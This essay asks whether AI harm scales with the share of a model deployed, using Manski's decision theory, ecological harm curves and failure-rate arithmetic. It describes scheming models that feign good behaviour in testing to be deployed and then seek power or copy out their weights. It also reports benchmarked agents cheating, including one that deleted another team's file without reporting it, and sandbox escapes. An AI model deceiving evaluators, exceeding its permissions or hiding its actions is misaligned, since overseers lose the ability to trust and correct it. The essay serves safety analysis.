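# Does AI Harm Scale in Proportion to the Share Deployed?

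## The question and the terms it uses

Partial deployment means giving an AI system only some of the use it could have, for instance by offering a new model to a tenth of a company's customers while the rest stay on the old one. Developers already release models gradually. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO*, reported one case from June 2026. Developers can have many reasons for doing this, but the one that matters here is that they may not know what goal their model has.

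Suppose a developer has trained a new model that has behaved well in every test. The model may have the safe goal of doing what its users ask, or it may have a dangerous goal and be behaving well for now so that it gets released. The test results fit both possibilities equally well. The developer could release the model to everyone, shelve it, or release it to a tenth of its users and see what happens.

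Limiting a model to a tenth of the use it would get in a full release is appealing. If the model is safe, some people benefit at once while the others wait. If it is dangerous, the developer hopes for about a tenth of the damage that a full release would have done. That hope assumes that harm shrinks in proportion to the model's share of use. This is plainly true for some kinds of harm, but for others, a tenth of the use could bring nearly all of the harm or almost none of it.

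### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

Training rewards a model's behaviour, and different motives can produce the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three families of models that would all score as well as possible in training. A "fitness-seeker" seeks reward or something close to it. A "schemer" has a different long-term goal and behaves well so that it will be deployed, where it can do more. A "kludge" combines narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that happen to add up to a high score. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses the same three categories.

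The three types behave differently after release. The essay predicts that schemers will try to gain long-term power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers may well keep pursuing whatever earns reward locally, and a kludge's behavior depends on its drives. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says motives matter because nearly identical behavior in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment.

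The equivalence is an idealisation, because real training does not fully optimise behaviour. The original essay grants that a schemer might give itself away, for example by trying to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's computers when lying low would have kept it in use. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about the goal, but tests may not reveal it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognises when it is being tested may look harmless in the test and act differently once deployed.

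A goal in this condition is *set-identified*, meaning that the evidence narrows it to a set of candidates but not to a single one. The idea comes from econometrics. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) stresses that more observations alone do not close this kind of gap, which requires better data or stronger assumptions. If both goals predict polite answers, a million more polite answers will not help the developer tell the goals apart.

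Computer scientists face the same problem when they try to infer what someone wants from demonstrations or from choices between two courses of action. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint that rules out some candidate goals. The goals that remain form the "feasible set". If a person prefers one route to another, that rules out the goals under which the second route scores higher, but many others remain. Most existing methods then pick one of the remaining goals arbitrarily and treat it as the true one, which can lead to serious errors.

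Decision theory offers a way to proceed without assuming that the model's goals are safe or that they are dangerous. Decision theorists call each way the world might be a *state of nature*, and these are the two main states here. As Manski notes, the theory does not cover possibilities that nobody has conceived.

### X-pox

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) uses an imaginary disease, x-pox, to show why a split decision can be attractive when the state of nature is unknown. Everyone in a community will be infected, and everyone who goes untreated will die. Researchers know that one of two treatments works, but not which one. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for an experiment.

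The health agency can give everyone the same treatment, and then either the whole population lives or the whole population dies. Or it can give half the people one treatment and half the other, so that exactly half are certain to survive. Only the community can hedge in this way, because each patient gets just one treatment. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either course. The argument for splitting gets stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the agency can then learn from the first wave which treatment works and save everyone in the second.

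A split limits *regret*, the welfare lost by a choice compared with the best choice for the true state of nature. If the agency gives everyone treatment A, its regret is zero if A works and the entire population if B works. With a half-and-half split, its regret is half the population in either state, so a planner who minimizes the largest possible regret (the minimax-regret rule) will split.

Other planners may choose differently. In an earlier version of the story, in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, Manski (2005) gave one treatment a 0.3 probability of working and the other 0.7. A planner who cares only about the expected number of survivors gives everyone the likelier treatment and accepts a 30 per cent chance that humanity dies out. A planner who measures welfare by the logarithm of the survival rate, which falls steeply as that rate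 nears zero, gives the likelier treatment to 70 per cent of people and the other to the rest.

All of this assumes that a wrong treatment for x-pox harms only the people who get it. Manski calls such a treatment *individualistic*, meaning that what one person receives does not affect what happens to anyone else. Suppose instead that the wrong treatment made each patient a carrier of a second disease, fatal even to people whom the right treatment had cured. Splitting would then be the worst thing the agency could do, because half the town would be certain to get the wrong treatment and everybody would die. Giving everyone the same treatment would at least leave a chance that everybody lived.

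Real policies can also have this problem, and Manski's 2009 paper ends with an example. A government could regulate carbon emissions differently from firm to firm, but it could not confine the consequences to the firms that emit, because everyone shares the same climate.

An AI system can do either kind of harm. It can give bad tax advice that hurts the client who follows it, or sabotage a power grid and hurt people who have never used it.

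### Three harm curves

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, working on its own task with its own context (the text and files it is working from). A large service runs many instances at once, all from the same weights. Let N be the number of instances at full deployment. The *share deployed*, z, is the fraction of possible use that goes to the system, from 0 to 1, so the number of instances running is n = zN. If full deployment would mean a million instances, deploying a tenth means 100,000.

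The *harm curve*, h(z), gives the harm at share z as a fraction of the worst harm, H, assuming the system's goals are dangerous. If the amount of harm depends on chance, h(z) is the average. The curve does not include the probability that the goals are dangerous, for which the developer may have no credible estimate.

Harm is *proportional* when halving the share deployed halves the harm, which makes the curve a straight line. For example, if each leaky dishwasher ruins only its own kitchen floor, selling half as many means half as many ruined floors.

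Weeds provide good examples of the other two shapes. *Managing the impact of invasive species* (Yokomizo, Possingham and colleagues, 2009) plots the economic damage from an invader against its population density. Some invaders do most of their damage while they are still rare. Foreign buyers may restrict imports of grain once it contains more than a certain level of weed seed, and extra seed beyond that level makes no difference to the trade. A farmer who halves a heavy infestation of wild radish, one such weed, may therefore save nothing. This kind of harm is *saturating*, meaning that the curve climbs steeply at small shares and then flattens. AI harm would have this shape if one escaped instance were enough to cause a catastrophe.

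*Threshold* harm stays near zero until there is enough of whatever causes it, then rises sharply. Paterson's curse, a pasture weed, is poisonous to livestock, but the animals avoid it while it is sparse, so a few plants do little harm and the losses come when the weed is dense. Harm from a dangerous plan that needed thousands of AI instances acting together would follow a similar curve.

The difference at small shares is large. The formula and settings that Yokomizo and colleagues used give the following damage, as a percentage of the maximum:

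| Density, relative to the most the land can support | Saturating | Proportional | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 46% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| Half | 99% | 47% | 1% |
| Nine tenths | almost 100% | 89% | 54% |

(Their "linear" curve bends very slightly, which is why the value is 9 and not 10.) These settings illustrate the shapes and are not measurements of a particular weed or an AI system.

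Read as harm curves, the columns describe three different tradeoffs for a developer who releases a tenth of the full deployment. If the model is safe, the developer forgoes nine tenths of the benefit in every case, assuming that benefits are proportional to the share deployed. If the model is dangerous, the release causes a tenth of the full harm, nearly half of it, or almost none, depending on the curve. A saturating curve could also be steeper than the one shown here, and releasing a tenth would then carry almost all of the risk.

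Yokomizo and colleagues found that not knowing the curve relating an invader's density to its damage matters most for invaders that are harmful at low density, because managers typically act too late and do too little. With invaders that are harmful only at high density, managers can overspend and barely reduce the damage. The AI counterparts would be a developer who wrongly thinks a one-tenth share is cautious, and one who holds back a useful system at shares that wouldn't hurt anyone.

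A system may also have more than one curve, just as the same weed can have different curves in different habitats or for different measures of damage. A single model might well do proportional harm through bad advice and saturating harm through an attack on critical infrastructure. The ecologists also drew an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, climbs faster in the middle and then levels off.

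### A tenth of what?

So far "share" has meant both the share of users and the share of instances, which can differ. Companies often release a model by user. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's Chat Tab* (2026) describes a version of that model going out to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise tiers, so the share depends on who has which subscription. But a tenth of users can account for far more than a tenth of use, particularly if they run the model all day.

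A developer can also limit the model's tasks, letting it draft letters but not write software, or limit its permissions. With limited permissions, every customer might have the model, but no instance could send email, spend money or change files on a company's servers. Limiting permissions may contain a dangerous model better than limiting users, because it restricts what each instance can do rather than how many instances there are.

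From here on, "share deployed" means the fraction of instances running, unless users, tasks or permissions are specified. Instances are the better unit because something can go wrong in each one separately, and because harm that needs joint action depends on how many instances can act. Counting users can understate the number of instances, since one programmer may start fifty.

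## The fractional allocation result and what it assumes

Manski's argument for splitting leads to a formula that calculates a share from three numbers, none of which is a probability. He derived it for a planner choosing between a familiar treatment and an innovation. A developer deciding how far to replace an old model with a new one faces the same choice if the formula's assumptions hold.

### Deriving the share

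Let W be society's welfare if everyone stays with the status quo. The planner knows W from experience. Nobody knows what welfare would be if everyone had the innovation, but the planner can say it lies between a worst case, L, and a best case, U. The choice is difficult only if L is below W and U is above it.

Now suppose that a share z of the population gets the innovation, which would bring welfare v if everyone had it. If treatment is individualistic, the result is a weighted average of the two:

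(1 − z)W + zv

If v turns out higher than W, the planner should have given everyone the innovation, so the regret is (1 − z)(v − W), which is at most (1 − z)(U − W). If v turns out lower than W, the planner should have left everyone on the status quo, so the regret is z(W − v), which is at most z(W − L).

Raising z reduces the regret from withholding a good innovation and increases the regret from releasing a bad one. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

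(1 − z)(U − W) = z(W − L)

Solving for z gives the minimax-regret share:

z = (U − W)/(U − L)

Manski illustrates this with a school district that is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Without the programme, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in the next four years. The district has no idea how they would do with it, so the average could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula gives (4 − 2.7)/(4 − 0), or 0.325, so about a third of the pupils should attend.

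For the AI case, count welfare as 0 if the developer keeps the old model. Suppose that releasing the new one to everyone would be worth 1 if its goals are safe and would cost 9 if they are dangerous. Then W = 0, U = 1 and L = −9, and the best share is 1/10. The numbers are made up, but they show how the two regrets trade off:

| Share deployed | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Larger of the two |
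|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Compared with shelving the model, releasing it to a tenth lowers the largest regret only from 1 to 0.9. At the best share, z, the largest regret is (1 − z) times what it would be with no release, so a share of a tenth reduces it by a tenth. If the worst case were −99, the best share and the reduction would both fall to 1 per cent. The reduction is much larger compared with full release, where the largest regret is 9.

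The formula also requires a specific figure for the worst-case loss. A developer who suspects the loss could be 99 rather than 9 has to plan for 99, and one who cannot put any upper limit on the loss ends up with a share of zero.

### Planners who would not split

A planner who assigns a probability to danger may have no reason to choose a split. Let q be the probability that the model's goals are dangerous. Expected welfare at share z is then z(1 − q) − 9zq, or z(1 − 10q). This is a straight line in z, so it is highest at one end. The planner releases the model to everyone if q is below 10 per cent and to nobody if q is above it. At exactly 10 per cent, all shares are equally good. Manski (2023), in *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, gives the general result that when welfare is linear, someone who maximises expected welfare has a reason to pick one end unless the two ends tie.

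The 10 per cent figure appears twice because the probability of danger at which the expected-welfare planner switches always equals the minimax-regret share, (U − W)/(U − L). With the same stakes, a minimax-regret planner gives the model a tenth of the use. An expected-welfare planner gives it all of the use at a 9 per cent chance of danger and none at 11 per cent, so a small error in a guessed probability can reverse its decision.

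A *maximin* planner picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome at share z is −9z, so the planner shelves the model. The size of the possible benefit makes no difference, so this planner would shelve even a model that might bring a gain of 1,000 and at worst a loss of 0.01. Manski calls the rule "ultra-conservative" for this reason. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that, in the problems it studies, maximin rules keep the status quo regardless of the data.

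A larger share is always better if the model is safe, and a smaller share is always better if it is dangerous, so no share does at least as well as another in both states. None of these choices can therefore be ruled out as simply a mistake. The case for the one-tenth release depends on accepting minimax regret as the right way to choose, and people can reasonably reject it.

Test data can also remove the reason to split. Manski considers a planner who has run an experiment on the innovation and whose only problem is a small sample. If welfare is linear, the sensible rules give everyone the innovation when the number of successes is above some cutoff and nobody when it is below, with a split possible only at the cutoff itself. The minimax-regret rule has this form too. But that planner's data are direct evidence of how well the innovation works. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial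 Identification* (2023) lists what researchers know about the harder case, in which even unlimited data would leave the answer open. In that case, minimising the largest average regret sometimes gives a split and sometimes doesn't.

If a model would pass every test whether it was safe or dangerous, its developer faces an extreme version of the harder case. The test results give the developer no reason to deploy a different share than they would have chosen without testing.

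### The split does not require linear welfare

The analysis so far has assumed that society values each unit of average welfare equally, but it might not. Losing the second half of a population could be much worse than losing the first half, because nobody would be left to recover. Manski allows for this by letting social welfare be f(average outcome), where f can be any strictly increasing function. If f is a straight line, this reduces to the linear case.

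His Proposition 2 assumes that each of two treatments is better than the other in some state of nature, and that the largest regret changes continuously with the share. Under those conditions there is exactly one minimax-regret share, and it is strictly between 0 and 1. This is true whatever the shape of f and whatever the reason for the planner's ignorance.

The proof compares the largest regret in two groups of states. In the states where the old treatment is better, the largest regret is zero if nobody gets the new one, and it rises to some positive number as the share grows. In the states where the new treatment is better, the largest regret starts positive and falls to zero when everyone gets it. The first regret starts below the second and ends above it, so the two must cross, and they cross only once because the first only rises and the second only falls. The larger of the two regrets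 is smallest at that crossing, which can't be at either end because one regret is zero there and the other is not.

Manski assumes individualistic treatment before the proof starts. He needs this assumption to write the average outcome as an average of the two treatments' outcomes, weighted by their shares.

The shape of f does change the size of the share. If f is the logarithm, and all outcomes are positive, the formula becomes

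z = W(U − W)/[W(U − W) + U(W − L)]

The AI example includes a zero and a negative number, so we add 10 to every value before taking logarithms, which gives W = 10, U = 11 and L = 1. The linear formula still gives 10 per cent, and the logarithmic one gives 9.2 per cent. Manski also suggests a more sharply curved function for x-pox, −1/s², where s is the survival rate. Here it gives 7.9 per cent.

Curvature matters more when the innovation could multiply what society already has. With W = 1, U = 10 and L = 0.1, the linear share is 91 per cent. The logarithmic share is 50 per cent, because a tenfold gain and a tenfold loss are the same size in logarithms.

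An expected-welfare planner may also split when f is curved, as with x-pox. With the shifted AI numbers and logarithmic welfare, this planner releases the model to everyone only if the chance of danger is 1 per cent or less. At 5 per cent the best share is 56 per cent, at 9 per cent it is 11 per cent, and at 10 per cent or more it is zero. The maximin planner still shelves the model, because changing f does not change which outcome is worst.

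### A third option, or a cost of splitting

The proof relies on there being only two treatments, and so only two regret curves, which cross once. With three or more treatments, that single crossing disappears. Manski gives an example in which a third treatment does exactly as well, in every state, as the best split between the other two. Giving everyone the third treatment is then as good as splitting, so a split is no longer the only answer.

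A developer may do better by restricting what the model can do. Suppose that taking away its permission to run code or send messages would halve its benefit, from 1 to 0.5, and cut the worst loss from 9 to 0.5. Releasing this restricted version to everyone gives a regret of 0.5 in either state, compared with 0.9 for releasing the unrestricted model to a tenth of users. No mixture of full release, restricted release and no release does as well, so the best hedge here is to give everyone the restricted version.

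Some people also object to splitting because they think it wrong to treat people differently when nothing relevant distinguishes them, even if the treatment is assigned by lot. In the *International Economic Review* in 2009, Manski represented this objection by subtracting a fixed amount from welfare whenever the planner splits. The best choice could then be a split or a single treatment, depending on the numbers. In the AI example, the split beats shelving by only 0.1, so shelving is better if the deduction exceeds 0.1. The deduction could equally represent the expense of running two models side by side.

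### When outcomes depend on the share

Proposition 2 allows f to be curved, but this does not cover cases where the average outcome is itself nonlinear in z. The function f describes how much society minds a given average outcome, which the proposition assumes is linear in z. If a tenth of people get a bad treatment, a tenth of the harm occurs, and f then describes how bad that is. *Interaction* can make the average outcome nonlinear before f is applied. If the effect of one unit's treatment depends on how many other units get it, a tenth of the use may not cause a tenth of the harm.

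For example, suppose a disease kills a tenth of a town. The function f determines how much worse it would be to lose two tenths. Whether doubling the number of carriers would double the number of deaths depends on interaction, which is also what the harm curve h(z) for an AI system is about.

Manski acknowledged in his 2009 paper that diversification may be "technically impossible due to unit interactions in treatment response". In his carbon example, a government also can't learn which policy is better, because there are no separate climates to compare.

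Harm to bystanders can still be proportional to the share. If climate damage rose linearly with total emissions, halving the number of loosely regulated firms would halve the damage they add, even though everyone suffers it. Similarly, if an AI system sends spam to people who have never used it, a tenth of the instances would send about a tenth of the spam. Individualistic treatment guarantees proportional harm but isn't necessary for it, and the formula only needs the total harm to be proportional, whoever bears it.

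Manski's later work on vaccines deals with interaction directly. *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, the opening chapter of his 2025 book, places vaccination and climate policy in separate chapters from the diversified treatment of individuals. One reason to separate them is that interaction can make a split the best choice even for a planner who knows everything, whereas with an individualistic treatment that planner would give everyone the better treatment.

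*Vaccination Planning Under Uncertainty, With Application to Covid-19* (Manski, 2021) uses a model in which infection spreads until a given fraction of the population is immune and then stops at once. Suppose that this fraction is 70 per cent, that nobody is immune to begin with, that the vaccine is perfect and that a case of illness costs ten times as much as a vaccination. Each vaccination prevents one case until 70 per cent of the population is vaccinated. Further vaccinations prevent none, so a fully informed planner would stop at 70 per cent.

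Regret is then measured against a different benchmark. In the AI example, the best share was 1 if the model was safe and 0 if it was dangerous. But suppose a dangerous model could do no harm until thousands of instances were running, and did useful work below that threshold. The best share in the dangerous state would be just below the threshold, so shelving the model would carry some regret in both states.

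The vaccination planner may not know where the threshold is. In *Vaccination with partial knowledge of external effectiveness* (2010), Manski assumed the planner has seen the illness rate among unvaccinated people at one past vaccination rate. The planner also knows that this illness rate does not rise as more people get the vaccine, but does not know how fast it falls. Manski first discarded every vaccination rate that was sure to be a mistake, then applied minimax regret to the rest.

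His setup can produce a split, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that health workers vaccinated half of an earlier, similar population and that 20 per cent of the unvaccinated fell ill. The vaccine is perfect, and a vaccination costs a twentieth as much as a case of illness. Any rate below half is a mistake, because vaccinating everyone would be cheaper however the disease spreads. Above half, the planner can go wrong in two ways:

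- The planner stops at a rate v when slightly more vaccination would have ended the disease. The regret is up to 0.2(1 − v), the cost of the illness among the unvaccinated.
- The planner continues to v when the disease would have died out just above half. The regret is up to 0.05(v − 0.5), the cost of the unnecessary vaccinations.

The two regrets are equal at v = 0.9, so the minimax-regret planner vaccinates 90 per cent of people. A planner who cared only about the worst outcome would vaccinate everyone. The minimax-regret allocation is still fractional despite the interaction because the two regrets still change smoothly and in opposite directions as v changes. In particular, vaccinating slightly too many people wastes only a few vaccinations.

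Deploying slightly too large a share of an AI system could mean losing everything. If the developer can't rule out a threshold just above zero, every positive share has a possible regret of 9, so a minimax-regret planner doesn't deploy the model at all.

The crossing argument works for any harm curve that starts at zero and rises without a jump, as long as the regret from holding back a safe model falls smoothly to zero. The harm curve can bend in either direction, which changes where the crossing is. If the curve starts very steeply, the crossing can be at such a small share that the split is hardly better than shelving the model.

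A jump in harm at the start can remove the crossing. Suppose that running even a handful of instances immediately brings some harm J. Shelving has a smaller maximum regret than any positive share if J is larger than the benefit of full release, but some positive share still does better if J is smaller. In the example, partial release is worthwhile only if the first few instances bring less than a ninth of the worst harm.

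One way to hedge does not depend on the harm curve. The developer could draw lots, releasing the model to everyone with a probability of one tenth and otherwise to nobody. Manski distinguishes this lottery from a fractional rule, which fixes the shares in advance. Because the developer never runs the model at an intermediate share, the expected harm is a tenth of the worst harm, whatever the curve's shape. But the lottery limits only the average harm. There is still a one in ten chance that the developer releases the model to everyone, and if the model's goals are dangerous, the full harm follows.

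Interaction also makes a small trial less informative. Manski (2014), in *Vaccine Approvals and Mandates Under Uncertainty*, points out that a vaccine trial shows how much illness occurs at the trial's vaccination rate but not at other rates. Similarly, a year without incidents at a tenth of full deployment would be evidence about the risk at that level but much weaker evidence about the risk at half of full deployment, especially if the harm required many instances acting together.

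Manski notes an exception for populations that divide into isolated groups, whose members can infect one another but nobody outside. Researchers can then treat each group as a single unit and try different vaccination rates in different groups, as one team did with Hutterite communities in Canada. Similarly, if a developer released a model to a tenth of a large number of similar organisations, and nothing it did in one could affect the others or anyone else, the expected harm would be about a tenth of that from releasing it to all of them, even if a single instance could ruin the organisation it worked for. Manski adds that modern populations rarely divide up like this. An AI instance with internet access is not isolated in this way either.

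## From a failure rate per instance to total harm

Whether a tenth of the use brings a tenth of the harm depends on how much harm a second failure adds to the first. Two clients who follow bad tax advice lose about twice as much as one. But if one AI instance sets off a catastrophe that destroys everything of value, a second instance that fails the same way adds no harm.

### Mistakes that add up

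For wrong advice, faulty code or a bad prescription, expected harm is a simple product:

expected harm = number of uses × failures per use × severity of a failure

Suppose a model writes a million small programs a year, one in 200 has a serious bug, and each bug costs $400 to fix. The expected cost is $2 million a year. If the model wrote a tenth as many programs, the expected cost would be $200,000 a year.

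This works as long as the failure rate and the severity stay the same at every level of use. They stay the same if each harm affects only the user, can be repaired, and does not affect the next one. A bug in one shop's website meets these conditions, but a bug in a software library that thousands of other programs rely on does not, because the harm it causes depends mainly on how widely the library is used.

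Repair matters because damage that nobody fixes can grow. But some irreparable harms are still proportional to the share deployed. Nobody can undo a patient's death, but if a faulty system treated ten times as many patients, about ten times as many would die. Harm stops being proportional when one failure is so large that little remains for the next one to destroy.

One failure can also affect how likely or harmful later ones are. If bugs arrive faster than a company's engineers can fix them, each new bug stays in place longer and does more harm, so total harm grows faster than use. If the first few errors lead the developer to correct the model, later errors become rarer, and total harm grows more slowly than use.

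The average harm is proportional to the number of users even if the failures are not independent. For example, a single flaw could make the model give all its users the same bad advice, so that the harm comes all at once.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A medical pilot in Utah fits these conditions well. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began using an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reported that the pilot accepts only mild to moderate cases and sends the rest to a human doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin.

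A wrong choice will usually leave one person with irritated skin or untreated acne, and a doctor can then change the treatment. The patient can also seek compensation. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which runs for twelve months, forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm that the system's outputs cause.

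ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. (ASCO AI in Oncology describes these reviews as daily.)
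- In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

To move up a stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The company says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. Suppose the other 4 per cent are all mistakes, and that each patient gets one prescription. With 100 patients, the system would make about four mistakes, and the physicians would stop them. With 500 patients, it would make about 20, which a physician would find within a week or so. With 10,000 patients in the last stage, it would make about 400, of which the monthly samples would catch about 40.

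The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of patients, but harm grows slightly faster because later mistakes go unnoticed for longer. Harm could also outgrow use if the company took on harder cases. For example, 10% more patients could bring far more than 10% more harm if the new patients had severe acne and needed stronger drugs.

Even so, a gradual release handles this kind of harm well. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system renewed existing prescriptions, and the reported incidents posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If something similar happens with acne creams, the state can stop the programme with little harm done.

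A first stage with no serious harm is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, though that may be good enough for acne creams. If 3 per cent of patients would have a serious adverse event, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100.

### Harm that needs to happen only once

Now suppose that the model's goals are dangerous and that any instance might start a catastrophe. The *failure rate*, p, is the chance that one instance does so over the period considered, such as a year. The chance that it does not is 1 − p. If the instances fail independently, the chance that none of n instances starts a catastrophe is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

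1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model, which may all share the same goal, but it makes a useful starting point. With an invented failure rate of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Instances (n) | Expected number that start a catastrophe (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
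| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Cutting the number of instances from 10 million to 1 million lowers the risk from near certainty to 63 per cent, a reduction of only a little over a third. Cutting it from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces the risk by nine tenths.

The middle column is exactly proportional to the number of instances, just as with acne prescriptions. The last column flattens because the catastrophe counts only once, however many instances start it. An extra instance makes a difference only if it starts a catastrophe and none of the others does. The probability of that is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost p when few instances are running and about 22,000 times smaller when 10 million are.

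When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so the risk depends almost entirely on np. While np is below 0.1, the risk is close to np itself and the curve is nearly straight. Almost all of the bend lies between 0.1 and 3. Above 3, the risk is over 95 per cent and the curve is nearly flat.

To turn this into a harm curve, suppose that a catastrophe causes the worst harm, H, and that nothing else the model does causes any. At share z there are zN instances, so

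h(z) = 1 − (1 − p)^(zN)

The shape depends on pN, the expected number of instances that would start a catastrophe at full deployment:

| pN | 1% share | 10% share | 50% share | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The curve is proportional in the top row and saturates steeply in the bottom row, although the type of catastrophe is the same in both. A service can move down the table just by growing. If pN is 0.01 and the number of instances at full deployment rises a thousandfold with p unchanged, pN becomes 10. A tenth of the new deployment is then far riskier than all of the old one.

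These figures all assume that the AI has dangerous goals. If the developer thought there was a 1 per cent chance of that, the overall risk in every cell would be a hundredth of the number shown, but a partial release would still remove the same share of the risk.

### Time and tasks

Since p covers a fixed period, running a model for longer has the same effect as running more of it. With 100,000 instances and a failure rate of one in a million per year, the risk is 9.5 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years. With a million instances, the risk would be 63 per cent in one year. A small share therefore mostly delays failure, which is valuable only if the developer uses the extra time, for instance to learn more about the model's goals.

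Instances also differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 100,000 out of 10 million instances can run code on outside computers, and that each of these has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a catastrophe. The others cannot start one. The average failure rate is still one in a million and the total risk is still 99.995 per cent. Shutting down nine tenths of the instances at random leaves a 63 per cent risk. Shutting down only those 100,000 removes the risk completely and keeps 99 per cent of the use.

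In practice, the danger will not be so neatly confined. But when risk is concentrated in a few kinds of work, which instances the developer runs matters much more than how many.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The two kinds of harm differ partly in whether the developer gets another chance to fix the system. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize control, because retraining would come too late if they could.

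Christiano puts an upper limit of ρk on the damage that a system can do before its developer corrects it. Here ρ is a limit on how much welfare a single decision can destroy, assuming that the system behaves well from then on, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect.

Suppose a service makes a million decisions a day and its developer needs a week to retrain it. Then k is 7 million. If no decision can cost more than $10, the damage before retraining is at most $70 million. At a tenth of the deployment, the service makes a tenth as many decisions in that week, and the limit falls to $7 million.

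For a catastrophe, ρ is the worst harm. Reducing k from 7 million to 700,000 gives no useful guarantee, because a single decision could cause one. The smaller deployment may still make a catastrophe less likely, by an amount that depends on np.

Retraining also improves the system's decisions over time. Christiano wants the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that has the right goals, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Four times as many decisions would then allow only twice the total shortfall, so the average shortfall allowed per decision would fall. He argues that ordinary training could achieve this if the developer could score each decision correctly. The proof covers a simpler class of problems than training a neural network, and he relies on informal arguments for neural networks.

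A situation that is low-stakes in this sense can still end badly. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards make every large change slow. AI systems could not take over suddenly there, but things could still get worse through thousands of steps that people don't understand. Each step would do little damage, and retraining would not help if nobody recognised the steps as harmful.

He suggests that the problem of giving AI systems the right goals divides roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar division, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. A developer can tolerate a fairly high failure rate in low-stakes decisions, because the failures are visible and each one helps to correct the system. For catastrophes, a rate of one in a million may be too high, and there may be no failures to learn from until it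 is too late.

### What evaluators have measured

Evaluators measure how often models misbehave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are models that use tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks in many steps. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

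Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Faisal also reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 per cent of the time.

Deleting files is mostly a proportional harm. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a hundred similar runs would produce about one case of cheating, and a thousand would produce about eight. Treating 0.8 per cent as p in the at-least-one formula would give a 99.97 per cent chance of catastrophe after a thousand runs, which is plainly wrong for this kind of behaviour.

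Cheating may still be evidence about more serious risks. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it is, at least when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but nobody knows how to convert a rate of deleting files into a probability of catastrophe. A model that cheats ten times as often on ordinary tasks need not be ten times as likely to cause a disaster.

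Anthropic has tested something closer to the start of a catastrophe, namely whether a model will leave its sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less likely to do so in controlled tests. But a deployed agent with internet access may not be in a sandbox at all.

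### The same behaviour with different denominators

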